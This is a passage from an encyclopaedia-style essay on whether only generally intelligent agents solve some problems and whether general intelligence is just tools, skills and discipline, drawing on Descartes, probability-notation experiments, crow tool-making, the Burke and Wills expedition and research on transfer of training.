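# Whether some problems are solved only by agents with general intelligence, and whether that intelligence is a set of tools, skills and discipline

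## What the argument says

General intelligence is the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Philosophers have asked since at least the seventeenth century whether a special faculty gives people this ability, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask what a machine would need to have it. One argument makes two claims. The first is that some problems can be solved only by generally intelligent agents. The second is that general intelligence is nothing more than the right combination of tools, skills, disciplined application and input data. No canonical text seems to state the whole argument. Its parts come from the philosophy of mind, psychology, AI and research on animal minds, and a writer who accepts one claim may well reject the other.

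Sending a probe to Mars is an example of a problem that, on this argument, only agents with general intelligence can solve. The team needs a theory of gravitation, the mathematics to turn it into a flight path, and engines, radios and heat shields. It must include people who can weld a fuel tank and people who can judge when a simplified calculation is good enough. They have to test every part and recheck the arithmetic, because a single wrong unit can cause the loss of the craft, and they have to know where Mars will be on the day of arrival. A beaver also solves an engineering problem when it dams a stream, but it relies on an instinct that is useful for little else. Humans build both dams and probes without an instinct for either. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, includes a similar comparison: a falcon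 would drown in the sea and a whale would die in the air, but people have designed machines in which they fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales.

### The terms

A problem is a situation together with a goal it does not yet meet. An agent is anything that acts toward goals, such as a person, an animal, a computer program or perhaps an organisation. Organisations are included because they have done things no single person has, such as sending a probe to Mars. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay from an online forum, ranks people with computers and people in organisations as closer to general intelligence than people on their own.

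An agent solves a problem when its own actions achieve the goal, and would do so again in similar conditions, rather than by luck. It is not always obvious whose actions achieved the goal. Roitblat (2025) argued that the generative AI models of the time succeeded because people had already solved most of the problem for them by supplying a well-structured task, the model's architecture and the training data, which left only a simple computation. Where this is true, the people and the model solved the problem together, and the success shows little about the model alone.

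A tool is a method, notation, concept or instrument that one agent can pass on to another and that is useful for a whole class of problems. Calculus and telescopes are both tools. A skill is a practised ability to do a kind of task well, which includes knowing when a tool applies. Discipline means applying a method steadily and checking the work until the problem is finished. Input data are the information about the particular problem that the solver has or can obtain.

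A trivial specialist can solve a problem that a far more intelligent agent does not, simply because the specialist has one item of information. Suppose someone picks a long random string, computes its hash (a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original) and stores the string in a small program. The program can then output the string that has this hash. *General intelligence*, an encyclopaedia-style article on the concept, points out that no other agent could do so without obtaining what the program has stored.

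The definition of general intelligence given above is close to one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled in 2007 from some seventy earlier definitions: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments (reported in Chollet 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*). It leaves open what that ability consists of. Otherwise, the second half of the argument would be a matter of wording rather than a discovery. The definition also allows degrees of generality. Deep Blue played chess and no other board game, whereas the methods behind the Go program AlphaGo also mastered chess and Atari video games. If Anyone Builds It calls those methods more general for that reason, though they could not fetch milk from a shop. The book also suggests judging generality by how much an agent learns rather than how much it knows. Suppose one newcomer to a town memorises the routes to her office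 and two shops, while another studies the map. The first may be quicker on her three routes, but the second can drive anywhere and could even help lay out another town.

### Two claims

The "only" claim is that some problems are solved only by agents with general intelligence. The bundle claim is that general intelligence is nothing more than a combination of tools, skills, discipline and input data. The first claim is about who solves the problems, the second is about what their ability consists of, and neither implies the other. For example, a person can be sure that only a locksmith will open a certain safe without having a view on whether locksmithing is more than picks, practice and patience.

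An engineer who had worked on a Mars mission might well believe both that only agents with general intelligence can solve some problems and that this intelligence is a set of tools, skills and discipline. She would say that no beaver or chess program could have done the work, and that the people who did it used nothing more mysterious than training, instruments, procedures and measurements.

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes held something close to the view that some problems can be solved only by agents with general intelligence. He thought that nothing without reason could act well across the whole of life. He rejected the view that this intelligence is a set of tools, skills and discipline, because he thought reason was not a collection of parts.

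The reverse combination is also coherent. Someone may think that general intelligence is a very large toolkit, but that any single problem needs only a small part of it, which an engineer can build into a narrow machine. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* offers some support for this view without quite adopting it. It observes that programs with no understanding of anything won at chess, and that a system without general intelligence won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* It also suggests that one might make a good generalist by networking specialists together, but leaves open whether such different specialists could work together at all.

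Chollet gives grounds for denying both claims. He argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can "buy" any level of skill at a task for a system that generalises poorly, so success at a particular task does not demonstrate intelligence. He makes one exception, for a task that consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. His argument therefore leaves open whether only agents with general intelligence can solve problems of that sort. Against the claim that intelligence is a set of tools, skills and discipline, he defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On that definition, an agent's current skills are a product of its intelligence, just as a chess program is a product of its programmers' intelligence.

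A defender of the bundle can answer that learning is one more skill. A commenter on the forum essay proposes a "skill acquisition module" that would not be intelligent by itself but would generate specialised modules for new domains. But if whatever turns out to matter for success counts as a skill, no observation could count against the bundle claim. The claim has content only if "skill" is defined beforehand, as a practised ability at some identifiable kind of task. Whether learning in general is such an ability is then a question for psychology and for experiments with machines.

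### Four premises

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Some problems need several tools, several skills, discipline and data together.
2. An agent that lacks any of these finds no other route to the solution.
3. An agent that has all of them needs nothing further.
4. Having this combination is what the words "general intelligence" name.

If all four claims are true, some problems can be solved only by generally intelligent agents, and the intelligence of those agents consists only of a combination of tools, skills and discipline.

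The argument has a gap, because "this combination" first means the set of things that one problem requires and later means something much wider. Suppose a program had exactly the methods, data and checking routines required for a flight to Mars. It might still be unable to dam a stream. If so, it would not be generally intelligent by the definition above, and the last premise would be false of it. The argument works only for problems so varied or unpredictable that the combination they require is already wide.

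Some problems can probably be solved only by agents with general intelligence. A commenter on the forum essay gives the example of Columbus, who had to divide his time between courting royalty for money, inspecting ships and testing the crew, when each decision affected the others. Separate predictors could advise him on each task, but something would still have to weigh their advice together. A real Mars mission looks more like Columbus's problem than like a calculation of orbits, because it also involves a budget, suppliers and unexpected faults.

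Few people would dispute that some problems need many things at once. The premise that there is no other way to solve them is much easier to challenge, since a single alternative refutes it for a given problem, and alternatives are often found. Natural selection produced dam-building in beavers without any engineer. Programs came to play chess by searching through far more positions than a human player could. Several narrow systems might divide up a task that none of them could do alone. Roitblat's point counts against this objection, because some of these apparent alternatives may indirectly be the work of human intelligence, but it does not apply to the beavers' dam-building.

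The premise that nothing further is needed faces a different objection. An agent may have every relevant tool and be practised in each, and still have to recognise which to use in a situation it has never met. The definition of skill above includes knowing when a tool applies, but this answers the objection only for familiar situations, because practice with a tool in one setting does not necessarily teach an agent that the tool fits another. The bundle claim is most likely to fail on this point, and the difficulty goes back to Descartes.

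### Descartes's universal instrument

In Part V of the *Discourse*, Descartes imagines machines shaped like human bodies that copy human actions as closely as practically possible. He says two tests would still distinguish them from people. First, a machine might utter words, even suitable ones when somebody touched it in a particular place, but it would not arrange words to answer whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. Second, although it might do some things better than any person, it would fail at others.

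Machines fail, he argues, because they act only from the arrangement of their parts, which he calls organs, and each action needs its own arrangement. Life's situations call for so many different actions that a machine that acted well in all of them would need an enormous number of arrangements, and it is "morally impossible" for one machine to contain so many. People do act well across these situations, so he concludes that they are guided by reason, a "universal instrument" available in every situation, rather than by a store of special arrangements.

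Descartes extended the reasoning to animals. Many of them surpass people in certain actions but show no ability in others. He took this unevenness as proof that they lack reason, since an animal that outdid us by reason would outdo us in everything. He added that a clock, which consists of wheels and weights, measures time more exactly than a person can. Beavers and clocks are both specialist systems, evolved or built for one narrow class of problems. The proof from unevenness is the weakest part of his case, because people's abilities are uneven too. People cannot navigate by echo as bats do, and no living grandmaster can match the best chess programs.

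The strength of the conclusion depends on the phrase "morally impossible". Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, takes the French *moralement impossible* to mean impossible for all practical purposes. On this reading, Descartes was making an empirical bet that better machines could overturn, not claiming to have proved a necessary truth. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, agrees that the impossibility is practical. But he reads Descartes as allowing that a sufficiently complex machine, at least one built by God, could exhibit any behaviour at all, though it could never act to reach an end of its own. The "only" claim therefore changes with the reading: Wheeler's puts some results beyond machines in practice, while Newman's may leave the results within reach and rules out only the manner of producing them. Solving, as defined above, is a matter of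 results, so Wheeler's reading is the one that bears on the argument.

As a prediction about machines, the inference has an obvious weakness. A general-purpose computer does not need a new arrangement of parts for each action, because the same parts can run a new program. *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) opens with Alan Turing's 1948 remark that the very limited machinery in use until about 1940 had encouraged people to believe that machines could do only straightforward, even repetitive jobs.

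Wheeler thinks this reply is insufficient. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot has to fetch its power supply from a room that also contains a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the supply, but the bomb is on the wagon too. An improved model tries to check every consequence of every plan before it acts, and it never acts because there are too many consequences, nearly all of them irrelevant. Giving it rules of thumb about relevance doesn't help, since it must then work out which rule is relevant. Philosophers call this the frame problem. An obvious way to avoid it is to treat reason as a set of specialised tricks, each of which uses only its own information. Wheeler objects that something still has to select the right trick when the situation changes, and if a general reasoner does the selecting, the frame problem returns. He concluded in 2008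 that Descartes's challenge remained essentially unanswered, but he was judging the machines of that time, not later ones.

Some modern thinkers defend the idea of a universal instrument without appealing to an immaterial soul. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said in a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are extremely general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, another forum essay, makes a similar claim about people. It argues that working memory limits only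 how much they can hold in mind, and that pen and paper can extend this limit.

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They write that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they could handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems even if brains were approximately universal computers, which the paper considers far from obvious. Finite resources seem the right standard for testing whether some problems are solved only by agents with general intelligence, since an agent that would need unlimited time to finish a problem does not solve it.

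General intelligence can be real even if no intelligence is perfectly general, because a definition that requires a wide range of goals does not require all of them. *General intelligence* lists as a fallacy the conclusion that imperfect generality leaves nothing to explain. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a second objection that is harder to dismiss. They say people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humanity as the model of it. If "a wide range" means the range that humans cover, the claim that only general intelligence can solve some problems means just that doing what humans do takes what humans have. To claim more than that, a defender has to name a problem and describe what solving it requires without mentioning people.

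Descartes objected that the bundle would need too many parts. He assumed that each action needs its own arrangement, so no machine could hold enough of them. But a method such as long division works for any pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever divided. If a modest number of such methods covers a large part of what life presents, the number of parts is no longer an obstacle, and his case rests on the problem of choosing among the methods.

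## Tools that make problems solvable

Most ten-year-olds who have learnt long division can divide 1,944 by 27, but they would be stuck if the numbers were written as MCMXLIV and XXVII. Long division works through a number column by column, and Roman numerals have no columns. A Roman clerk would have used an abacus instead. The notation the child has inherited makes the problem easy for her, even if she is no cleverer than the clerk.

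The British psychologist Richard Gregory thought of tools as stores of intelligence. In *Mind in Science* (1981) he borrowed the terms "potential" and "kinetic" from physics. Potential intelligence consists of answers somebody has already found and built into an object or a body of knowledge, and kinetic intelligence is the work of finding new ones. A pair of scissors holds a good deal of potential intelligence because its designers worked out how to cut cloth cleanly, leaving the user little to work out.

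Some tools exist only in people's heads. In *Outsmarting IQ* (1995), the American psychologist David Perkins used the word "mindware" for whatever people can learn that helps them to think and solve problems. In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), the psychologist Keith Stanovich used it for the rules, knowledge, procedures and strategies that a person can retrieve from memory when making a decision. He used the idea to explain why people with high IQ scores can still reason badly, for instance because they have never learnt any probability theory. Both psychologists thought that people also differ in how well their brains process information, so neither claimed that intelligence is only a set of tools, skills and discipline.

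Mindware includes both tools and skills. The formula for compound interest is a tool that a teacher can explain in a minute. A pupil may need weeks of exercises before she notices, without a prompt, that the formula applies to a loan offer, because noticing when to use a tool is part of a skill.

### One problem in two notations

Suppose 1% of the women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. Mammography gives a positive result for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? In an earlier study that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) cite in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%.

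The correct answer is 7.8%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, divides the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 0.078

The same problem is much easier when stated as counts of women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is 7.8%. This version requires only one addition and one division of whole numbers.

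Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. They wrote each problem in four versions, using either percentages or counts and giving either three figures or two. The two-figure versions skipped a step, so for mammography the students learnt directly that 103 women in 1,000 test positive and that 8 in 1,000 both test positive and have cancer. Each student answered every problem in two versions, a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to the nearest percentage point and the student's written working showed a valid method.

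| | Three figures | Two figures |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 16% correct | 28% correct |
| Counts | 46% correct | 50% correct |

On the mammography problem alone, 43.3% of the students who saw the two-figure count answered correctly. Counts also help experts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians answered four diagnostic problems correctly 46% of the time when the information came as counts.

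Nobody had taught the students anything, so the threefold improvement in the three-figure problems came from the notation. However, the experimenters had applied the tool for them, doing one of the multiplications by turning "1%" and "80%" into "8 women". Students who are given the counts benefit from the tool, but they have it only if they can make the conversion themselves. Roitblat's point about AI models, that people had already done much of the work by structuring the task, applies to students too.

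Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think evolution explains part of the effect, because animals and people encounter events one at a time and keep rough tallies of them. Their results do not depend on this explanation, since counts require fewer operations and that alone predicts the results. In a second study, with 15 students in Konstanz, they replaced "the probability is 1%" with "1% of women", which sounds more like a count but leaves the arithmetic unchanged. The new wording did not help. The students used a valid method 60 times with it and 66 times with the old wording.

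About half of the answers were still wrong even in the easiest version. In 97 of 446 cases, the students gave the number of people who had both the condition and the sign of it, which in the mammography problem would be 8 in 1,000, and did not compare it with the number of positives. They had every figure they needed and could certainly divide, but they lacked the skill of seeing which two numbers to compare.

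### A hook nobody has shown you

A harder test for an agent is to make a tool it has not been given. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes one of the best-known tests of this kind, which came about by accident. Two captive crows had to choose between a hooked wire and a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial the male took the hooked wire away, and the female, Betty, bent the straight wire into a hook and lifted out the bucket.

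The experimenters then supplied only straight wire. Betty wedged one end in sticky tape or held it with her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She retrieved the food with the bent wire in nine out of ten valid trials, and the male retrieved it once with an unbent wire. This slightly overstates her success, because a trial was valid only if one of the birds got the food. The count excludes seven trials in which a bird dropped the wire into the tube where neither could reach it.

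Psychologists later gave the task to children, with a sticker in the bucket and a pipe cleaner for wire. In *Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011), children aged three to five consistently failed to make a hook. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* puts the success rate at about 5% for children under five and about half for eight-year-olds. Children outside Britain, where Beck and colleagues worked, also struggle with the task. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that 67 of 208 French and Serbian children (32%) made a working hook unaided. According to *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*, children in Bushman communities find it just as hard, although they have more practice at making their own toys.

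Yet the children seem to have nearly everything the task requires. Most four-year-olds pick the hook when they can choose between a hooked wire and a straight one. Letting some of the children bend the material beforehand, so they knew it would keep its shape, barely helped. Nearly all of them can make a hook after an adult shows them how. *Children’s limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* compares the problem to tying shoelaces, where a child may be capable of all the necessary movements but is still unlikely to discover the knot without seeing somebody tie it.

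The comparison doesn't show that a crow is more inventive than a five-year-old, because Betty, unlike the children, had used ready-made hooks before she made one. Children did much better when experimenters let them use a ready-made hook first. A University of Birmingham news item, *Paper explores children’s tool innovation*, reports that four- to seven-year-olds then performed at least as well as the birds.

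Betty's originality is also less certain than it first seemed. Tests with 18 wild-caught crows suggest that she may have bent twigs before her capture, according to Science News' *Betty the crow may not have invented her hook-bending tool trick*. But habit can't explain everything birds do with wire. Betty later bent or unbent strips of aluminium as each task required, as *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) reports. Rooks, which are not known to use tools for foraging in the wild, also bent wire into hooks in an experiment mentioned in University of St Andrews' *Tool-bending birds prompt ‘clever crow’ rethink* (2016), and some orangutans do it too.

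The hook problem therefore does not support the "only" claim, since crows, rooks and orangutans solve it. It matters more for the premise that an agent with the right tools, skills and data needs nothing further. The children had wire, knew that it bends, could recognise a hook as useful and could bend one when shown, yet they did not think of making one. A defender of the premise can reply that the idea of making a hook is itself a tool, which the demonstration supplied. This is reasonable, because a concept that one person can pass to another fits the definition of a tool. But, as with skills, somebody has to list the necessary ideas before seeing who succeeds, because otherwise no result could count against the premise.

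### Better solvers or better learners

People solve far more kinds of problem than crows or apes do, and there are two obvious explanations. They may be better solvers individually, with more memory, faster learning and longer foresight, or they may be better at absorbing what their society has already worked out, so that an adult comes to a new problem with methods that thousands of other people found. Both may be partly true. The more the second explanation accounts for, the stronger the case that intelligence is a set of tools, skills and discipline, because tools are the part of intelligence that people can pass on.

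Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing apes with children too young for school. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and fetching a reward with a stick. The social tasks involved following someone's gaze, understanding a hint about where food was hidden, or copying a solution they had just watched. If people simply have more mental power of every kind, the children should have led by about the same margin on both kinds of task.

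On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68% correct and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. The gap was widest in social learning, in which an experimenter demonstrated how to solve a simple but not obvious problem. The children succeeded in 86% of their attempts, the chimpanzees in 10% and the orangutans in 7%. The chimpanzees did better than the children at using a stick to pull in a reward that was out of reach, by 74% to 23%.

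Tomasello and Moll (2010) concluded that the difference between people and apes could not simply be more "cerebral horsepower". They added that there was no general factor, or g, in the scores. This factor is a statistical summary of how people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together.

The results favour the view that people start out with an unusual talent for learning from others, though the case is weaker than it looks from the figures. A guess could be correct in 90% of the physical tasks but in only a third of the social ones. Lucky guesses tend to hide real differences in ability, so the physical scores may look more alike than they should, although guessing can't explain the chimpanzees' success with the stick. The toddlers matched chimpanzees with an average age of ten on physical problems, but this doesn't mean that people's own abilities stay at that level.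 An experiment with toddlers also can't show how much of the later growth comes from instruction and how much from a maturing brain.

Herrmann and colleagues raise another difficulty themselves. The children did better than the apes at some physical tasks that required judging a hidden cause, such as working out from the noise of a shaken cup where the reward was. People might then differ from apes in understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's intentions, which would be a broader ability than a gift for social life. Somewhat similarly, *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* links the development of children's tool use to reasoning about how objects work more than to knowing what they are for, and notes that tool-making keeps improving until the age of 16 or 17.

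### Burke and Wills

Expeditions offer a different test, because they sometimes strand capable adults in places where their inherited tools don't fit. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) describes Robert Burke's attempt to cross Australia from south to north. In 1860 he left his base at Cooper's Creek with three companions, Wills, King and Gray, and with camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks. They reached the tidal swamps of the north coast in eight weeks, but the return took longer and Gray died on the way. When the other three got back to the base, their support party had recently left. They set out for the nearest settlement, 240 kilometres away, and their supplies ran out again.

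The local Yantruwanta people lived well along the same creek. They gave the explorers fish, which the explorers never learned to catch, and bread made from nardoo, a water fern. The explorers gathered nardoo and made their own bread, but did not know how to remove its poison. They ate what seemed to be enough and grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died. King lived with the Yantruwanta for several months until a search party found him.

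Henrich and McElreath conclude that people depend heavily on what they learn from others. The explorers had big brains, training and special equipment, but they did not work out how to make nardoo safe or design a rat trap. The tool they lacked was a method, which the Yantruwanta could have taught them. They applied themselves steadily to the wrong method, and this effort did not make up for the one they lacked.

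Other accounts complicate the moral. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* also blames poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* points out that the explorers could have learnt the method from the people around them, and that Burke considered Aboriginal people inferior. It also says that King went looking for the Yantruwanta, whereas Henrich and McElreath write that he wandered off delirious and the Yantruwanta rescued him. If the library is right, the survivor was the one who went to the people with the knowledge. Other explorers saw the advantage of this before they set out and, according to *The Aboriginal Story of Burke and Wills*, recruited Aboriginal companions to find the way, track, protect the party and obtain food and water.

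The case is limited evidence about what people can work out for themselves, because the three men were starving and had only a few weeks to experiment with a plant that was slowly poisoning them. A healthy team with a laboratory and a year might have found out how to treat nardoo, though it would have brought many inherited tools with it. The example may also be unrepresentative, since a writer who wants to illustrate the limits of individual cleverness will naturally choose expeditions that ended badly. Still, the Yantruwanta had methods suited to that country, while the explorers had methods suited to a different one. That is a much more likely explanation for the Yantruwanta's survival there than their being better than the explorers at everything.

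The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has built a general account of human success on cases like this one. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports his belief that the human brain tripled in size over two million years because people needed to acquire, store and organise cultural information. The Leakey Foundation's *Culture the engine of human adaptation* says that another group of British explorers starved because they lacked local knowledge and could not acquire it in two years. It says that people are cleverer than other primates but "not nearly smart enough individually" for all the problems they have to solve.

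On this view, the agent that solves the hardest problems is often a society working over many generations. An engineer on a Mars mission could not have invented calculus, metallurgy and radio by herself, but she counts as generally intelligent partly because she was able to learn them.

### Somebody had to invent each tool

The natural reply is that every inherited tool was once new. The Yantruwanta could not have learnt how to treat nardoo from one another unless somebody had first discovered how. If people solve problems with tools that earlier people made, the explanation only moves the intelligence back in time, because the inventor of each tool must have managed without it.

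A mathematical model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, which Henrich and McElreath describe, supports part of this reply. It compares animals that learn for themselves with animals that copy others in a changing environment. Learners take risks that copiers avoid, such as poisoning themselves when they test mushrooms by eating them, so copiers do better while they are rare. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy one another, and their behaviour falls behind changes in the environment. Their advantage shrinks until they do no better than learners. At that point the population as a whole is no better off than if every member had learnt alone.

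Copying raises the success of the whole population only under further conditions. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two other researchers on cultural evolution, showed that it can do so if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate, or if it lets people accumulate methods that nobody could work out in one lifetime. In both cases, some members still have to find things out for themselves. Psychologist Nicola Cutting's *Why Do Children Lack Flexibility When Making Tools?* argues that human cumulative culture requires both rigid copying, which keeps a method intact, and flexibility, which allows somebody to change it.

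So the reply defeats any theory on which general intelligence is nothing more than inherited tools, but it does not show that each tool had a brilliant inventor. Henrich and McElreath attribute methods like the treatment of nardoo to the efforts, errors and insights of many people over generations. If each person changed one step and others kept the changes that worked, a method could improve even if no one solved the whole problem or understood why the method worked. The group also has to preserve each change so that the next person can build on it. Chimpanzees learn from one another to some extent, but if each animal has to rediscover the details for itself, the technique never becomes more elaborate than one animal can work out alone.

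The bundle claim also survives the reply if finding things out counts as one more skill, but its defenders must then explain how people invent new methods. For example, one of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants had never learnt Bayes' theorem, so he drew a beam to stand for all the possible cases. For a problem about German measles in pregnancy, he cut a piece from the right-hand end to represent the 0.5% of children with severe prenatal damage, and kept 40% of it for those whose mothers had had the disease. From the rest of the beam he kept 0.01%, for the undamaged children whose mothers had also had it. He then compared the piece from the right with the two pieces together, which gives the correct answer of about 95%. He had inherited the tools of percentages, drawing and multiplication, but the idea of treating a probability as a length he could cut was his own.

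## Skill and discipline

The student who drew a beam had no method for revising probabilities, but he knew that drawing a picture often helps. This advice applies to almost any problem, though it doesn't specify what to draw. AI researchers call such all-purpose procedures weak methods. A strong method, such as the formula for compound interest, gives the answer quickly but works only on its own class of problems.

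If general intelligence consists of tools, skills and discipline, how much a generalist must learn depends on whether weak or strong methods solve unfamiliar problems. A few weak methods, if they were enough, could be taught in a school. But if success depends on strong methods, a generalist needs a great many of them, and each takes time to learn.

### Weak methods and expert knowledge

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built a program called the General Problem Solver around a weak method, means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a smaller goal. Newell and Simon later gave the example of a father who has to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce.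 But the car won't start, so his next goal is to make it work. That requires a new battery, so he thinks of the repair shop.

The program solved logic exercises, the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs) and a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. But for each kind of problem, its programmers first had to describe the possible situations, list the permitted actions and specify which differences each action reduces. The father already knows that cars reduce distance and that repair shops have batteries, and means-ends analysis can't work without such knowledge or supply it.

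Chess players have a lot of knowledge of this sort. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. At the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others. He had learnt to see common arrangements of several pieces as single units, rather than having a better memory in general. Simon and Chase estimated that a master knows about 50,000 of these patterns. The study tested only three players. Later experiments found that masters have a slight advantage even on random boards, but confirmed the large difference between real and random positions.

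In *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?* (1989), David Perkins and the educational psychologist Gavriel Salomon described how opinion had swung from an early hope that general strategies explain good thinking to a belief that nearly everything depends on specialised knowledge. They thought both sides had oversimplified. They compared general skills to hands, which can grip all sorts of objects but need something to grip and must take a different shape for each. For example, looking for a counterexample is useful in both geometry and law, but finding one in law requires some knowledge of law.

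Some of the evidence comes from experts working on unfamiliar problems. The researcher John Clement asked technically trained people whether a spring would stretch further under the same weight if its coils were twice as wide. Most had no formula ready, so they tried extreme cases or imagined a simpler object, such as a bent rod. These weak, or general-purpose, methods worked, but the people using them already knew a lot about how materials behave.

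### Whether practice carries over

Transfer is improvement on one task from practicing another. Psychologists call it near transfer when the tasks are similar, such as two memory tests, and far transfer when they have little in common, such as chess and arithmetic.

People often fail to use a method they know, even when it suits the problem. In experiments in the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a beam strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of students thought of this unaided. Others first read a story about a general who splits up his army and sends it along several roads to converge on a fortress. Roughly 30% of them solved the problem, and about 75% did once the experimenters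 hinted that the story might help. Many students could therefore apply the method but had not noticed that it fitted.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have published a series of meta-analyses of training experiments. They measure effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.3 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. In 2016 they found that chess lessons improved children's academic and cognitive skills by 0.34 on average. In 2017 they found an effect of 0.16 for music lessons. The same year, they found that working-memory training in children had an effect of 0.46 on tasks like those the children had practised and 0.12 on tests of other abilities.

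Even the small effects may not come from the training. In most of the chess studies, the comparison group continued with ordinary lessons, so the chess players may have gained from the novelty or from expecting to improve. Sala, Gobet and other colleagues pooled existing meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music and chess in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). After they adjusted for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, average far transfer was zero.

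These experiments tested activities supposed to strengthen the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle, rather than the teaching of a method with many uses. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett found that two years of graduate study in psychology greatly improved students' statistical reasoning, including their reasoning about everyday events, while chemistry students hardly improved. The students had chosen their own subjects, so this was not a randomised experiment. But psychologists plausibly learn statistics from examples about people and then recognise the same patterns in daily life.

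Research on transfer poses one problem for the claim that general intelligence is a set of tools, skills and discipline. If most skills help only in the field where people learnt them, then either a generalist needs an enormous number of skills or something other than skill helps her in fields she has never practised.

### Problems nobody understands yet

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, claims that people can specialise in problems nobody yet understands. He contrasts these with problems like building bridges or treating infections, which known methods reliably solve, though they may need many experts and a lot of money. For fusion power or cancer, he argues, existing specialised methods are not enough, or the specialists would already have succeeded. He concludes that progress depends on skills that carry over from other fields, such as building models, learning from experiments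 and finding the bottleneck. He also recommends widely applicable subjects, including probability, programming, control theory and linear algebra.

One of his examples is the card game Proset. Each card has dots of several colours, and the player must find a set of cards on which every colour appears an even number of times. For example, a red-and-blue card, a blue-and-green card and a red-and-green card form such a set, because each colour appears twice. To find a set quickly among many cards, a programmer can write each card as a column of ones and zeros, with a one for every colour it has. A standard procedure from linear algebra then finds columns whose sum is even in every row.

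The procedure is routine, so noticing that it applies is the slow part. Wentworth thinks courses give students plenty of practice carrying out procedures but too little noticing when to use them. He suggests keeping 10 or 20 unsolved problems in mind and trying each new technique on them, as he did when he applied linear algebra to financial markets and to factoring large numbers.

His evidence is mostly his own experience. He doesn't compare people who studied this way with people who didn't, and he admits that he has never made heavy use of the exercises he proposes. Proset is a weak example of a problem nobody understands, since mathematicians understand it completely once somebody has written down the columns. He also doesn't rule out that a field whose existing methods have failed needs a new specialised method or a better instrument rather than a more general skill.

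The transfer findings make some parts of Wentworth's claim less likely than others. Linear algebra helps with Proset because Proset is a linear algebra problem, so the success can be explained without a generally stronger mind. It is more doubtful that skill at spotting bottlenecks carries over between fields. A plasma physicist and a cancer biologist might both say that they look for the bottleneck, but each needs years of specialised knowledge to recognise one, and their methods may share little. On the other hand, lessons in chess or music are a poor test of Wentworth's programme, which involves years of applying broad tools to varied problems. His emphasis on noticing also fits Gick and Holyoak's results well, because their students failed at that step.

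### Effort, persistence and checking

Effort is how hard a person works at a given moment, persistence is whether she continues until the problem is finished, and checking is looking for mistakes and correcting them. A student may concentrate for ten minutes and then give up, or work for hours without rereading what she has written. Most studies of self-discipline measure a mixture of the three.

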